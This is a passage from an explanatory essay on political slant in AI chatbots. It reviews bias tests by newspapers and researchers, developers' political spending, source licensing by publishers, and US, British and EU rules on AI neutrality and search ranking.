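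A *Washington Post* test in June 2026 produced very different results. According to the Hungarian business paper Világgazdaság, in *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026), reporters switched personalisation off, asked more than two dozen political questions and requested 30-word answers. Journalists then judged whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. Of the six models covered in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers, and Grok 4.3's answers varied the most. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* reports that 40% of Grok's answers gave only left-leaning arguments, 33% only right-leaning ones and 27% both.

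These results don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's. Anthropic asked for help with each side and compared the answers, while the *Post* asked a question and looked at which side's arguments the model chose. A model can write equally good essays for both sides and still lean one way when nobody specifies a side. The councillor's request for a briefing doesn't specify a side, so the *Post*'s method is more relevant to it.

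The 30-word limit forces a model to decide what matters most, as very short summaries did in the experiments on scientific texts. The limit may make a model seem more slanted than it would in longer answers, which have room for the other side, but Gemini usually fitted both sides into 30 words. The small number of questions is a bigger weakness, since a single answer could change a model's score by about three points.

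Judging the result also requires a view on due weight, or how much space each position should get. The Decoder notes that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, although Gallup has found majority support for it among Americans for decades. Weighting positions by American public opinion would give supporters more space. Weighting them by the views of the world's governments, or of researchers who study deterrence, could give a different balance.

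### What each test reaches

Neither developer's test measures which sources a model uses. OpenAI left out answers that rely on web search because separate systems find and select the pages. This excludes much of what voters see. In its April 2026 election update, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 92% and 95% of its test questions about the midterms.

Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked models to name one candidate in nearly 500 US races. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97% of its answers, while Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92%. Grok cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and X in 41%. GPT-6.1 Sol often cited Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. It also searched more often for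 candidates' positions on healthcare and abortion, while Grok searched more for immigration, taxes, crime and energy.

OpenAI objected that the researchers had used the service for software developers and had demanded a recommendation, which the ChatGPT app declined to give. This is a fair criticism of the percentages, but Parikh says simple prompts got similar recommendations from the apps. A model that looks up abortion before crime could also slant an ordinary answer about a candidate, even if it never recommends one.

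Researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy tested the app itself for *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). In the study, 160 people in five US states put the same questions to their own ChatGPT accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. The general effect of personalisation was similarly small, at roughly 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone and concluded that the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

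| Test | Sources | Salience | Register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired prompts | Not tested | Depth and counterarguments, but not which issue comes first | Qualifying and persuasive wording |
| Five kinds of bias | Excluded | Coverage of only one side | Charged or dismissive wording |
| 30-word answers | Not tested | Which side's arguments the model includes | Not tested |
| Forced choice of candidate | Sites cited | Issues searched for | Not tested |
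| Memory on and off | Effect of memory only | Effect of memory only | Effect of memory on tone |

None of these tests measures whether a model prefers American English or treats users differently for writing in a dialect. A model could pass all of them and still rewrite every resident's letter in the same polished style.

### Developers and users

Developers already set most of the defaults and can test and correct a model before anyone uses it, but they have interests of their own. *Választási információkat nyújt az amerikaiaknak a Claude* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site 444, cites a *New York Times* analysis which found that OpenAI and Anthropic had spent $55.7 million on campaign advertising and voter outreach for the 2026 elections. Anthropic's part includes a $20 million donation to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg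 Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic therefore has an interest in who wins when a voter asks Claude to compare two candidates on AI regulation.

Newspaper owners also have political interests, and readers can allow for those interests if they know about them and have other papers to read. Developers could likewise disclose their interests and let outsiders test their models. They can also hand some choices to others. Prem and Kshirsagar found in *AI Election Policy* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all rely on Democracy Works, the organisation behind TurboVote, for questions about how to vote. This is sensible for facts such as registration deadlines, although one mistake by Democracy Works could reach the users of all three companies.

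The developer still decides when such an arrangement applies. Before the midterms, 78% of ChatGPT's answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works. CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) repeated the test about a week after the vote and found that none did. The researchers had put the questions into the past tense, which may have contributed, but such a complete change suggests that OpenAI had switched the source on for the election and that the model had no lasting preference for it. ChatGPT also named a better match for the user's priorities in 34 of 616 answers, up from 2 of 576 before the vote.

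Letting users decide avoids imposing one company's priorities on everyone. The councillor could ask for official statistics first, or for the best case against the limit. The main difficulty is that the councillor's settings also affect people who never chose them. A wheelchair user has no say in what the councillor asks, and if the councillor asks only about traffic, the town may put speed humps beside the dropped kerbs where wheelchair users cross.

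Residents can vote a careless councillor out, but only if they find out what went wrong. A better safeguard is to limit what settings can change. A user could control the order and length of a briefing, but the assistant would still have to include serious harms and important caveats. The settings should also be visible, so that users know about adjustments and can reject them. The people in CITP's test hadn't asked for answers closer to their own party.

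### Publishers and the public

Publishers have some control over whether an AI product uses their pages, because they can block its crawler or sign a licence, but they make these decisions for commercial reasons. If the best local paper blocks the crawler, the councillor may get a worse briefing based on the remaining sources.

One reply is that an AI company has no right to a newspaper's reporting just because its answers would be worse without it. This argument supports letting publishers control access and ask for payment, but not letting them buy a higher rank. An assistant could respect a licence and still choose among the available pages on their merits, and it could tell the user when a relevant source was unavailable.

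The public could have a more direct role. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the results. González Barman and colleagues suggest having a wider range of people rate answers. They think each rater doesn't have to be balanced, because raters with clear and opposing views can together produce a balanced model.

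When people vote, the majority can ignore those with unusual needs. If the town's residents voted on what a briefing should include, disabled access might get 8% of the attention, the same as in a proportional summary. A consultation can reduce this problem if its organisers use it to discover missing concerns rather than just count votes. They would also have to seek out people who rarely reply, and decide whether an American panel should set the defaults for a British town.

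A cheaper way to involve the public is to ask people which answers look slanted. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford Graduate School of Business, and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw some popular models as left-leaning. Prompting many of the models to be more neutral made more users trust them. These ratings measure perception, which a company has good reason to care about. But an accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who dislikes it, so a developer who trained only on perceptions might teach the model to leave out unwelcome facts.

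### Governments

Governments can require things that companies won't do voluntarily. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that bars federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", as Fortune (2025) quotes it. Under the order, language models should seek the truth, which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and be ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

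In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on the order. The office told agencies to put the principles into their contracts for language models and to ask sellers for documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a summary of how the model works. Sellers also have to give users a way to report answers that break the principles.

The neutrality rule concerns intentional judgements, so it doesn't fit many of the preferences researchers have measured. A model that accidentally learned to favour CNN over Fox News might comply, yet a company could have to explain a deliberate decision to balance the two. The exception for judgements that users can see is more useful because it gives developers a reason to publish their defaults.

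A government that defines neutrality can also define it to suit itself. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion, which the administration opposes, as its example of ideological dogma, and names no dogma from the right. The order can be defended as a customer setting terms for its own purchases, but those terms can affect everyone if companies don't want to maintain a separate model for officials. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* suggests that Anthropic published its test in response to this pressure. Anthropic says it has trained Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, well before the order, so the pressure can't explain the whole policy, though it may explain when the company published the test.

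Direct control of answers would also face legal limits in the United States. Fisher and colleagues point out that the First Amendment protects companies' speech as well as individuals', and that the Supreme Court has treated content moderation decisions as protected. A law that set how much space ChatGPT must give each party would probably face a court challenge.

British and European regulators have focused on competition. In October 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google's search business a special status that lets the regulator set rules for it. The status covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026, the authority proposed requiring Google to show that it ranks results fairly, including in AI answers, and to let publishers keep their content out of those answers.

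The European Union's Digital Markets Act forbids Google from favouring its own services in search rankings and requires the ranking conditions to be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory. In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was using publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode on unfair terms. Google's AI products have been found to cite Google's own pages, such as YouTube, more often than ordinary search does, and these measures could address that.

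Rules like these can't ensure a balanced answer, because a company could treat every website fairly and still cite mostly one side, or open every briefing with bus delays. But such rules are less open to political abuse than a rule about ideology, because a regulator can ask why YouTube ranks above the charity's leaflet without taking a view on the speed limit.
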